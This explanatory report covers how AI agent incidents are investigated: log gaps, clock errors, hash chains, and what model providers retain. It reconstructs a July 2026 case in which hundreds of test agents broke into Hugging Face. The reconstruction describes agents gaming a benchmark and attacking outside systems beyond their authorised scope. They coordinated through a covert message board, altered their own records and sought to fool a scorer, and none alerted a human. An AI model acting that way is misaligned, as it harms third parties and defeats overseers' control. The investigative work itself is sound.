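Investigators can also miss records that exist. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during tests. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude look more closely at the 9.2 million that the scan picked out, and found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

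A missing log entry doesn't by itself prove that an event didn't happen. In another part of Zhao's email case, the log that should contain a person's approval was lost in a storage migration. Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", because the approval may still have been given. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but Zhao notes that it doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. A single reliable log entry can refute the claim that a company's agents never access production systems, but confirming the claim requires evidence that the logs captured every access.

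### Clocks that disagree

The laptop's clock is fast, so the sample entries show the database deleting the table almost 40 seconds before the scaffold received the request to delete it. Anyone who took these times literally would conclude that the agent did not cause the deletion.

An investigator can measure the difference with an event that both machines recorded. Suppose the laptop sent the rejected password to the test server at 14:02:55.0 and received the error at 14:02:55.4, while the server recorded the rejection at 14:02:15.2. The rejection happened between those two laptop times, so the laptop's clock is between 39.8 and 40.2 seconds ahead of the server's. The scaffold's entry of 14:03:20.1 therefore falls between 14:02:39.9 and 14:02:40.3 on the server's clock. That is before the deletion at 14:02:40.5, provided the two database servers' clocks agree.

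Much smaller clock errors can matter too. In one of Zhao's examples, a firm's policy requires a person to approve an email before the agent sends it. The authorisation server recorded the approval at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway recorded delivery at 10:02:15. If the gateway's clock were five seconds fast, the email would have gone out a second before the approval. The agent's own entry for the email includes the approval's number, which didn't exist until the approval was given. If that entry is genuine, it is evidence that the approval came first, without relying on either clock.

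### Editing the log, and how hash chains reveal it

The transcript on the ticket company's laptop is an ordinary file, and the agent runs under the engineer's login, so the agent could edit it. If "deploy" has administrator rights on the production server, the agent might be able to change the log there too. OpenAI has reported agents trying to tamper with their own run records. The most direct protection is to send each entry immediately to a machine the agent can't access.

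A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a number of fixed length, and even a small change to the text produces a completely different number. In a chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the $i$-th entry, $h_i$ is its hash, $H$ is the hash function, and $\|$ joins two pieces of text end to end. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorisation system for agents that uses the widely used hash function SHA-256 and includes a sequence number in each row. Its checking program recalculates the chain and can report whether the first break comes from a missing sequence number, a wrong previous hash or altered content.

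SHA-256 produces numbers too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy hash function that joins the two numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by 97. The starting value $h_0$ is 50, and each entry has a two-digit code. The last column shows the hashes if someone changes the account in the first entry from "deploy" to "finance", which changes its code from 17 to 18.

| Entry | Code | Joined number | Hash | Hash after the change |
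|---|---|---|---|---|
| "deploy" logs in | 17 | 5017 | 70 | 71 |
| "deploy" lists the tables | 42 | 7042 | 58 | 61 |
| "deploy" drops `sales_archive` | 25 | 5825 | 05 | 14 |

If the editor changes only the text, the stored hash of 70 no longer matches the recalculated 71. Replacing 70 with 71 makes the second entry fail, and correcting each entry makes the next one fail, up to the end of the log. Removing the middle entry also breaks the chain, because joining 70 and 25 gives a hash of 41 instead of 05. An editor could easily find a different entry with the same hash under this toy function, but doing so with SHA-256 is infeasible in practice.

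*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a chain whose hashes also require a secret key. The tests altered, removed, reordered or forged entries in five ways, 100 times each, and the check detected all 500 changes. But no test removed entries from the end of the log. Removing entries from the end leaves a shorter chain without a break, so the ticket company's first two entries, with hashes 70 and 58, would pass the check with no sign of the deletion that followed.

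Someone who controls the whole log, and any secret key, can also change an entry and recalculate every hash it affects. The sequence 71, 61, 14 is consistent. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) therefore recommends regularly depositing the latest hash somewhere else, such as a write-once store or a public log. A saved copy of 05 would expose both the rewritten chain and the shortened one. The deposit doesn't protect entries added after it, so a company that deposits a hash once a day could lose a day's entries undetected. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) cautions that an append-only log within the operator's own systems still requires outsiders to trust the operator.

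### False or missing entries in an intact chain

A hash chain protects a log entry only after it has been written. If the scaffold had recorded the production server as the test server, the chain would have preserved the mistake. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by making the software of Aider, a coding agent, falsify its own record. The software left out a model reply in 14 runs and added an invented sentence in another 14, and the hash chain passed the check in all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The recorder guarantees the integrity of the events it receives, but can't guarantee that it receives them all.

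Zhao proves that signing or chaining log entries can't show whether an agent left out a forbidden action. Suppose an agent takes only permitted actions in one possible history, and in another takes the same actions plus a forbidden one that it doesn't log. The two logs are identical, so any rule based only on the log must give the same result for both. If it correctly certifies the agent in the first history, it wrongly certifies the agent in the second.

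Careful reading often misses changes to a record. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had tampered with them. Claude Sonnet 5 identified 49% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, identified 37% and wrongly suspected 10%.

Comparing the record with an independent one worked much better. Dai and colleagues ran a separate process that logged the messages between scaffold and model, every program that started and every file that changed. They then checked for items that appeared in only one record. In 84 runs for which they had fixed the rules in advance, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records.

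The operating-system part of that log was essential in a harder experiment. The researchers changed the result of a failed software test to a pass before either the model or the transcript received it, so the log of model messages contained the same false result as the transcript. But the operating system had recorded the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. The exit code exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide and raised no false alarms in 14 control runs. An exit code can't reveal every false output, though, and the study covered only tasks of at most seven minutes.

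None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. The ticket company does have an independent source for part of the run. Its operations team keeps the production log, which would contradict a transcript that placed the deletion on the test server. The provider is an independent source for the messages between the scaffold and the model, because it stores copies that a company could not alter even if it altered its own logs. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in those 84 runs, and every one matched their own log byte for byte.

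## What the model provider sees through its API

The provider's copies of an agent's messages are a good check on a transcript, but they cover only what passes through the provider's service, and many are soon deleted. How much an investigator can get depends on the model, the customer's contract and how soon someone asks.

### From arrival to deletion

The fourth request of the ticket company's run produced the command that deleted `sales_archive`. The request came with an API key, a secret string the provider uses to identify which customer's account to charge. It also gave the provider the history of the run so far, including a working password to the customer's live database, which the agent had just printed.

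The model then wrote its full reasoning and the tool call. Providers run classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as ordinary use and suspected misuse. OpenAI stores the classifiers' outputs with the prompts and responses in what it calls abuse monitoring logs. Dropping an unused table looks like routine database work, so a classifier for fraud or hacking would probably not flag it, and nobody at the provider would have a reason to read the exchange.

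Human investigators review accounts when they receive leads about them. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, these leads come from the company's detection tools, its enforcement team, partners and public sources. The investigators work out who is behind the activity if the evidence allows, and ban the accounts.

OpenAI keeps its abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* sets the same limit. Both companies make exceptions, such as when the law requires longer storage, and content may also be deleted sooner. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says the company stores conversations by default only for its most capable models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, and requires 30 days of storage for them.

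Some features keep records for much longer. If Anthropic hosts the agent as well as the model, it keeps the transcripts until the customer deletes them. Anthropic's Compliance API, which organisations can use to audit their staff's use of Claude, stores transcripts of Claude Code sessions run on employees' machines for six years by default. An investigator who finds that a laptop has deleted its transcript should therefore check which other Anthropic services the company uses.

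### Raw, summarised and encrypted reasoning

Anthropic's *Thinking* says that API customers can get summaries written by a different model in place of the raw chain of thought. Newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, return no reasoning text unless the customer asks for it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says that its customers also have to opt in to summaries and can't get the raw text. A company that wants even a summary must therefore turn it on before an incident. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna reports that his own session logs contained a 600-character encrypted signature with no text.

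Customers can estimate how much of the reasoning they don't see, because both companies charge for all of it. If the ticket company pays for 1,200 tokens of reasoning and receives a two-sentence summary, the summary leaves out most of the reasoning.

Summaries can also mislead an investigator about whom the model was writing for. Several recent Claude models write short progress updates between tool calls, addressed to the person watching. When a customer turns on summaries, the API returns these updates in the same form as summarised reasoning, with nothing to tell them apart. An investigator could mistake an update such as "Found another connection string, checking the tables" for the model's reasoning.

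The encrypted copy in the customer's transcript can outlast the provider's record. Under a zero-retention contract, the customer may hold the only copy, which only the provider can decrypt. Anthropic's documentation describes decrypting this copy to continue a conversation, but not to help an investigation, so the ticket company would have to persuade Anthropic to decrypt it for that purpose.

Encryption also makes experiments harder. On the newest Claude models, the API checks whether anything before a block of encrypted reasoning has changed. If the company replaced the word "tidy" in the engineer's message and resent the rest of the run, the API could reject the request. The company would then have to start again from the engineer's message and lose the recorded steps. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in its reply may not work, because several Claude models can refuse such requests.

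Organisations that run an open-weight model themselves have none of these problems. People who run gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, receive its raw chain of thought directly, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains what to do with it.

### What each party holds

In the original example, the ticket company is both the customer and the victim. If the connection string had instead led to a concert venue's database, and the agent had deleted a table there, the venue would have been the victim.

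| Evidence | Provider | Ticket company | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account behind the requests | Yes | Its own account only | No |
| Instructions and prompts | Yes, until deletion | Yes, in the transcript | No |
| Reasoning | Full text | A summary or nothing, plus an encrypted copy | No |
| Tool calls | As the model requested them | As requested and as the laptop ran them | Only commands that reached its server |
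| Effect of the deletion | Whatever the scaffold reported back | Whatever the server returned | Its own logs and the missing table |
| Similar behaviour by other customers' agents | Yes, if it stored their data | No | No |

The venue has the best evidence of the damage but is the least able to tell what caused it. Its log records a time, an account name and a network address, but nothing that indicates an agent was involved or which model it used. To learn which provider to ask, the venue would first have to persuade the ticket company to share its transcript.

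When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, any stored data stays with a fourth party, the cloud company, so an investigator has to ask Amazon or Google for it.

### What zero-retention contracts remove

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider does not store the prompt or response after processing a request. The name now covers several arrangements, and both companies still make exceptions. The table summarises their current terms.

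| Arrangement | Where prompts and responses remain | What the provider can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, older zero-retention contracts | Nowhere, once the response has gone out | Classifier results, and the content of flagged sessions for up to two years |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud storage | Automated systems scan the data and send any flags to the customer |
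| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | The category and severity of a suspected problem |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | On OpenAI's servers, encrypted | Results of automated checks, with no human review unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | On OpenAI's servers, if classifiers flag the content | Staff may read the flagged content |

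The older Anthropic contracts don't cover the company's most capable models unless it makes an exception. Anthropic keeps the classifier results to enforce its usage policy. OpenAI can move particular customers from zero retention to Private Retention or Safety Retention after giving written notice. It can use Safety Retention only to investigate or prevent severe risks. Whatever the contract, OpenAI also keeps images for manual review if they may show child sexual abuse.

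None of these exceptions would help the ticket company much. A classifier result might record that a request looked harmless, which the company could have guessed, and the deletion probably wouldn't trigger a flag. Zero retention mainly removes the independent copy that could be used to show that a transcript was altered. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and Private Safety Processing keep a record, but the customer holds it and may be the party under investigation.

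### Patterns across sessions and accounts

A provider that stores data can compare sessions that no single customer sees together. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes an example from OpenAI in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in a later conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could be ordinary research, but together they may be preparation for an attack, which a system that judges each request alone can miss. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds another case that such a system can miss, in which the agent itself keeps acting after the user has told it to stop.

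This view could also help explain an accident. If agents at fifty other companies had used production passwords they found in neighbouring folders that week, the model or the scaffold would be a more likely cause than the ticket company's engineer. The provider would also need to count the agents that found such a password and did not use it, since fifty cases out of sixty would point to the model or scaffold much more strongly than fifty out of a million.

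Published counts can't support that kind of comparison. In a study of cyber misuse, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026) points out that the 832 were only the banned accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail. The count also excludes accounts that nobody caught.

### What providers saw and what they inferred

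In August 2026, OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that were promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. The users were working with a chat product rather than an agent, but the provider's evidence has similar limits in both cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that they wrote prompts in Russian, asked for comments mostly in English, and told ChatGPT to hide any sign that the authors were Russian. They connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. OpenAI found the resulting posts on five social media platforms.

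OpenAI learned the rest mostly from outside its own records. Its models had not written the articles on the institute's website, so investigators searched for the originals and found that 34 of the 36 articles they sampled were copies. One article called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using a Slavic word for traffic light, which suggested machine translation. OpenAI concluded that the accounts "very likely" originated in Russia. It couldn't determine how the operators were connected to a handful of people in Israel who seemed to represent the institute.

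Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account that used Claude to write and rewrite political stories for about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles. The sites used the same hosting infrastructure, which helped investigators link them to one account and trace the operation to a French advertising agency. Anthropic suspected that one or more clients had a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but couldn't confirm who had paid for the articles.

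Anthropic says it cannot see such an operation once the operation goes live, and then depends on public research and data from other companies. It may also need help to notice an operation at all. It found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic only after a tip from outside researchers, although the operator had been using Claude to produce the material.

These reports are good evidence that a provider can sometimes reconstruct what a customer was trying to do. They can't show how often providers succeed, because the companies choose which cases to publish and outsiders can't read the prompts. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable it has found, not typical ones.

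### Where the provider can't see

The provider's largest blind spot is what happens when the customer's machines run a tool call. Anthropic lists its tools for shell commands, file editing and memory as client-side, which means they run in the customer's environment. In the ticket company's run, the provider received the command and the server's confirmation but could not know that the finance team still used the table. The provider would also have stored a false result if the scaffold had returned one.

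The provider has first-hand records only of the tools it runs itself, such as hosted code execution. OpenAI notes that when an agent uses an outside company's tools, that company's retention policy applies to the data it receives.

An API key also identifies an account, not a person. Anthropic reports that attackers used one stolen key for about three weeks, and that a hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The provider's records would initially point to the keys' legitimate owners. If someone had stolen the ticket company's key, the company would need its own laptop and network records to show that the requests came from elsewhere.

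OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says attackers may use different companies' models at different stages of their work, in which case each provider has only part of the record. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap access to "Claude" while secretly passing the requests to another model, so a buyer's transcript could name Claude even though Anthropic had no record of the run.

When someone runs an open-weight model on private servers, there is no outside provider to ask, and the operator can delete every record of what the model received and wrote.

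A developer's own research runs may also bypass the monitoring it applies to customers. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models, for example, missed a set of transcripts from its own tests. An investigator who asks a developer to search its API records should ask whether the search includes internal experiments.

Even a complete set of requests may not reveal their purpose. In the Central African case, the operator had Claude score staff articles on criteria that included political loyalty. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the operator gave it a neutral name and continued. Someone who read only the later requests could mistake them for ordinary staff appraisals.

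Finally, the model may be withdrawn before anyone thinks to test it. OpenAI shut down its video-generation API on 24 September 2026, so an investigator who learned in October of a harmful video made with it could no longer try the same prompt through that API. Encrypted reasoning can also become unusable when models are withdrawn. Only Claude Fable 5.2 and its sister model, Mythos 5.2, can read the reasoning that either of them produces. Once Anthropic withdraws both, customers won't be able to continue an old run with its original reasoning, and any such test will depend on Anthropic having kept a copy of the model.

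### Starting from public traces

People outside the provider and the customer often have to start with whatever an agent leaves on the open internet. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists five investigations of this kind that the nonprofit research organisation published in September and October 2026, three of them on its volunteer blog. The first concerned early agent activity and hacking attempts found on urlquery, a public service that scans web addresses and publishes the results. Another described agents that appear to have used aggressive techniques to get public data from US and Canadian government websites.

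In one of the volunteer investigations, two automated workflows had used public web services to analyse a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner. One had split its code across 42 web addresses. The investigators worked out that the task was a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test for AI models, but the entry ends "Model and operator unknown." The model and operator are also unknown in an investigation into searches of five historical newspaper archives, and its author describes the searches only as a possible new agent task.

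Public traces can therefore show what an agent did, and even what it was trying to do, without showing whose agent it was. A provider might quickly identify the account by searching its stored tool calls for those 42 addresses. But someone would have to ask the right provider before it deleted the data, and no provider could help if the operator had used an open-weight model on its own servers.

Investigators can sometimes identify the models involved. In another investigation, volunteers identified models from the MiniMax, GLM and Grok families that tried to get past registration and bot checks during benchmark runs, including registration with the US Environmental Protection Agency. The volunteers didn't establish that any attempt succeeded. The government servers' logs might show whether any did, but an outsider would need the agency's permission to read them.

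### Privacy and the length of storage

Short retention protects people who had no part in an incident. Agents' prompts can contain medical records, legal advice, unpublished accounts and, as in the ticket company's case, working passwords. Every extra copy is something a thief could steal or an employee could misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many customers must tell their own clients which outside firms hold their data, and that some rules strictly limit who may read it.

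These objections had a commercial effect. Anthropic introduced its 30-day data retention requirement with Claude Fable 5 to detect misuse spread over many sessions. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, hospitals and law firms found the model hard to adopt, and that Microsoft restricted internal use of it. OpenAI previewed its zero-retention alternative in August 2026, and Anthropic announced its own soon afterwards.

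Both designs are reasonable ways to detect misuse without giving the provider's staff access to private data. They are less suitable for investigating an accident, because the customer decides what outsiders see. The ticket company might happily share its records with its own engineers but be much less willing to share them with a venue that was planning to sue, and the venue never agreed to the contract that gave the company control of that evidence.

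Thirty days is also too short for damage that people discover late, such as a deleted table that nobody misses until the quarterly report. OpenAI's terms allow longer storage when it is reasonably necessary to protect a third party from harm, which could help a victim who comes forward early. Keeping everyone's prompts for years would solve late discovery, but it would expose a huge amount of private data for the sake of a few investigations. Legal requirements to keep certain records are more targeted.

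A provider could also keep a hash of each request and response for longer than the text itself. Anthropic already does something similar for a few moments under zero retention, when a customer uses a feature that compares one request with the next. If the customer later produced a transcript, the provider could use the hashes to check that the messages were unchanged, without having stored their content. This would restore some of the independent check that zero retention removes, but only if the customer still had the original text and was willing to share it.

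## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, reconstructed from its records

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The case is a good test of the three kinds of record because OpenAI held nearly all of them. It served the models, ran the machines the agents worked on and stored the transcripts. But OpenAI didn't realise its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

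### What the agents did

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. An agent proves success by submitting a "flag", a piece of data from inside the target. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that stop its products from helping with cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

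Many of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym's developers put the share at 30% to 40%. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave notes for one another in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. About 1,200 agents used it as a message board, and by 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the tasks the agents discussed there, 93% were ones no model had solved.

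About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face to find information about the test. Roughly 95% of them ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four of its private code repositories. Hugging Face says the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed connected with this test or a similar one.

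### Twenty-three days of clues

| Date | Where the clue came from | What it showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A network alert at OpenAI | Something was sweeping the research network for open ports | Traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue |
| 5 July | An alert after Artifactory went down, then Artifactory's accounts and settings | Someone or something had gained administrator control | Rebuilt Artifactory and resumed testing on 7 July |
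| 16 July | Hugging Face's security logs | An autonomous system had broken in | Published the incident without knowing which model was behind it |
| 19 July | An identity and access alert at OpenAI | Artifactory's accounts were making unusual calls | Traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs |
| 20 July | Files the agents had stored with an outside service | The files contained Hugging Face credentials | Compared the credentials with Hugging Face and found a match |

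The alert of 27 June worked well. Responders linked the port sweep to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. No record could have shown the attack on Hugging Face, which was still two weeks away, but the responders had already found the behaviour that led to it.

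Heavy traffic from agents then brought Artifactory down late on 4 July. Responders investigating the next day found an unauthorised administrator account and plugins that could run commands. They treated the problem as a compromised server, so they took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weak points they knew about. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not recognise the message board's significance at the time. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had found another way to leave messages.

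Hugging Face detected the intrusion without OpenAI's help. It uses language models to sort its security alerts, and a combination of signals exposed the attack. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, the day after the public disclosure, to ask, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. Fortune (2026) also reports that OpenAI had not known that its agents were hacking Hugging Face.

The agents had moved on to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and their activity there triggered the alert of 19 July. Nobody connected it to Hugging Face until the next day, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files in an account the agents had used on an outside storage service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response.

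A shared credential is strong evidence but not proof, because two different intruders can steal the same one. Hugging Face's investigation had also found two further matches, OpenAI's Artifactory address and the same storage account. Hugging Face might therefore have eventually traced the attack to OpenAI even if the agents had stopped on 13 July and never set off the later alarm.

All the clues in the table came from system logs, account settings or stored files, because OpenAI had not extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to research tests like ExploitGym. It mostly monitored the reasoning of agents that its staff used for coding. The company says that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI is describing how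 the monitor would handle an incident the company already understands, and it gives no rate of false alarms for the same period. OpenAI also now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This rule may matter as much as the new monitor, since the responders on 27 June had an alert and let the run continue.

### The view from Hugging Face

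Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company used more than 17,000 logged events to reconstruct the timeline and list the stolen credentials. It could tell from the pace and pattern of the events that an autonomous system was at work, but before OpenAI came forward, it didn't know which model was involved. It suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions, but the main model turned out to be neither.

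Hugging Face later published a fuller timeline. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Many of the details came from the agents' own logs, which a victim would not normally have. The agents had taken over a machine rented by a cloud company's customer and used it as a base. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine, then matched them against the logs of its own servers.

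The investigators also needed a language model to read so much material. They first tried leading commercial models, but the logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

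The logs were much less useful for counting the agents involved. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had attributed the attack to one or two agents until the outside inquiry. The shared base may help explain this, because hundreds of agents sending commands through one machine can look like a single intruder.

Hugging Face also concluded that "the agent" was trying to cheat by stealing the test's solutions. OpenAI had contributed to the timeline by then, as Fortune (2026) reported in July, so this conclusion may not rest on Hugging Face's logs alone. The agents' own reasoning shows that it is only partly right.

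### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between late July and mid-August. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought, and a copy of the message board. The board's 1.2 million entries were mostly fragments of files, which the investigators pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files.

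On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, and then about 200 more that it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much of the attack this selection covered, the investigators took a random sample of messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI traced six with a more thorough search, and a larger sample gave an estimate of roughly 30% coverage. OpenAI then invited the investigators back and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for the board's address. The investigators already had some of these.

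When METR repeated the check with 100 messages, it found the exact action that had sent 93 of them and the likely author of six more. METR concludes that it had the transcripts of nearly all the agents that used the board, and of a bit over 90% of what those agents did there. With a sample of 100, the true share of messages traceable to an exact action could plausibly be from about 86% to 97%. The check covered only messages on one board, so it can't detect agents that communicated only by other means. METR found some communication elsewhere, though it believes the amount was small.

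Many of the gaps came from technical resets that returned an agent's environment to an earlier state and erased its recent history, including the agent's memory of it. One agent found messages on the board that it had written, and noted in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them. The messages were still on the board, but the actions that produced them were missing from the transcript.

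The transcripts also recorded only an approximate start and end time, with no times for individual actions, and many agents ran for days. The investigators found steps where an agent had seen the time, for example in a reply from a web server, and used them to estimate the times in between. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 120, they would place step 110 at 14:05. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes.

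Those figures overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and the test mostly measured the places where they were dense. The worst estimate was about nine hours off. OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were accurate to within a few minutes. The method is accurate enough to show which day an agent joined the attack, but it may not be accurate enough to show which of two agents had an idea first. METR found that at least three agents seemed to have altered their records before the agent that made the practice popular, but it can't rule out an error in the times.

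Transcripts also can't explain events outside the agent. At around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that an AI classifier had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR thinks some outside process killed them but doesn't know which. The investigators could ask for data from OpenAI's infrastructure but couldn't search it themselves.

### Using AI to read the transcripts

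Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If all 1,300 transcripts had been just a million tokens long, one person would have needed about 65,000 hours to read them. The investigators therefore had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. OpenAI provided an estimated $400,000 in free API credits for the work, or about $300 per transcript.

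The AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow, and often buried the most important findings.

They also tended to take the side of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look like a routine check. The analyst didn't make clear in its write-up that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

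GPT-5.6 Sol's reports also called for caution because it was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, so the investigators were asking it to report on misconduct by other copies of itself. They saw no sign that it had lied, but they say they might not have noticed if it had. METR believes a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but acknowledges that no team could have read the material by hand in the time available.

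Comparing the two reports gives some idea of how reliable the details are. METR's estimated times for the main steps of the attack are within a few minutes of OpenAI's, but the agreement is not fully independent because METR took some technical details from the companies' timelines. METR says that on the morning of 10 July an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board, whereas OpenAI counts 14 in what appears to be the same discovery, which it places at 09:41. The difference hardly changes the story, but it might matter to a court or an insurer, and someone would have to check the original transcript to settle it.

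### What the agents wrote about their reasons

The logs at Hugging Face showed agents taking datasets connected with the test. The transcripts suggest they did this mainly because of a mistake they had made, although the obvious explanation is that they wanted the answers.

Before they attacked Hugging Face, the agents already had a way to work out the flag for any task. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the inquiry, says they developed this universal cheat within four hours. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained the flag improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so any of these agents could have passed by submitting the flag.

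The AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment and labelled every reason each agent gave for joining.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining credentials or infrastructure for general use | 66 |
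| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysts judged that about 60% of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30% by solutions or other agents' records. The exact percentages are doubtful, because METR had little time to check the labels and notes that the two motives are often hard to separate. An agent might, for example, want records of other attempts to learn about the scorer. The evidence that agents held the mistaken belief is much stronger, because METR found the belief throughout their messages as well as in their reasoning.

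The difference affects which measures would prevent a repeat. If the agents had only been looking for solutions, keeping the solutions off the internet might have been enough. But agents trying to defeat an imaginary scorer would still have had a reason to attack. Removing the impossible tasks, or telling the agents how OpenAI would actually score them, might work better.

The chain of thought also shows that many agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then gave its reasons for continuing: "However task impossible, peers doing it." A server log can show that an account had no permission to do something, but not whether the agent using the account understood this.

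METR found a few agents whose ethical concerns changed what they did. One recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of the attack. Another asked the board to approve emailing a researcher for access to a dataset, but dropped the idea after a third agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Across all the transcripts, the analysts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

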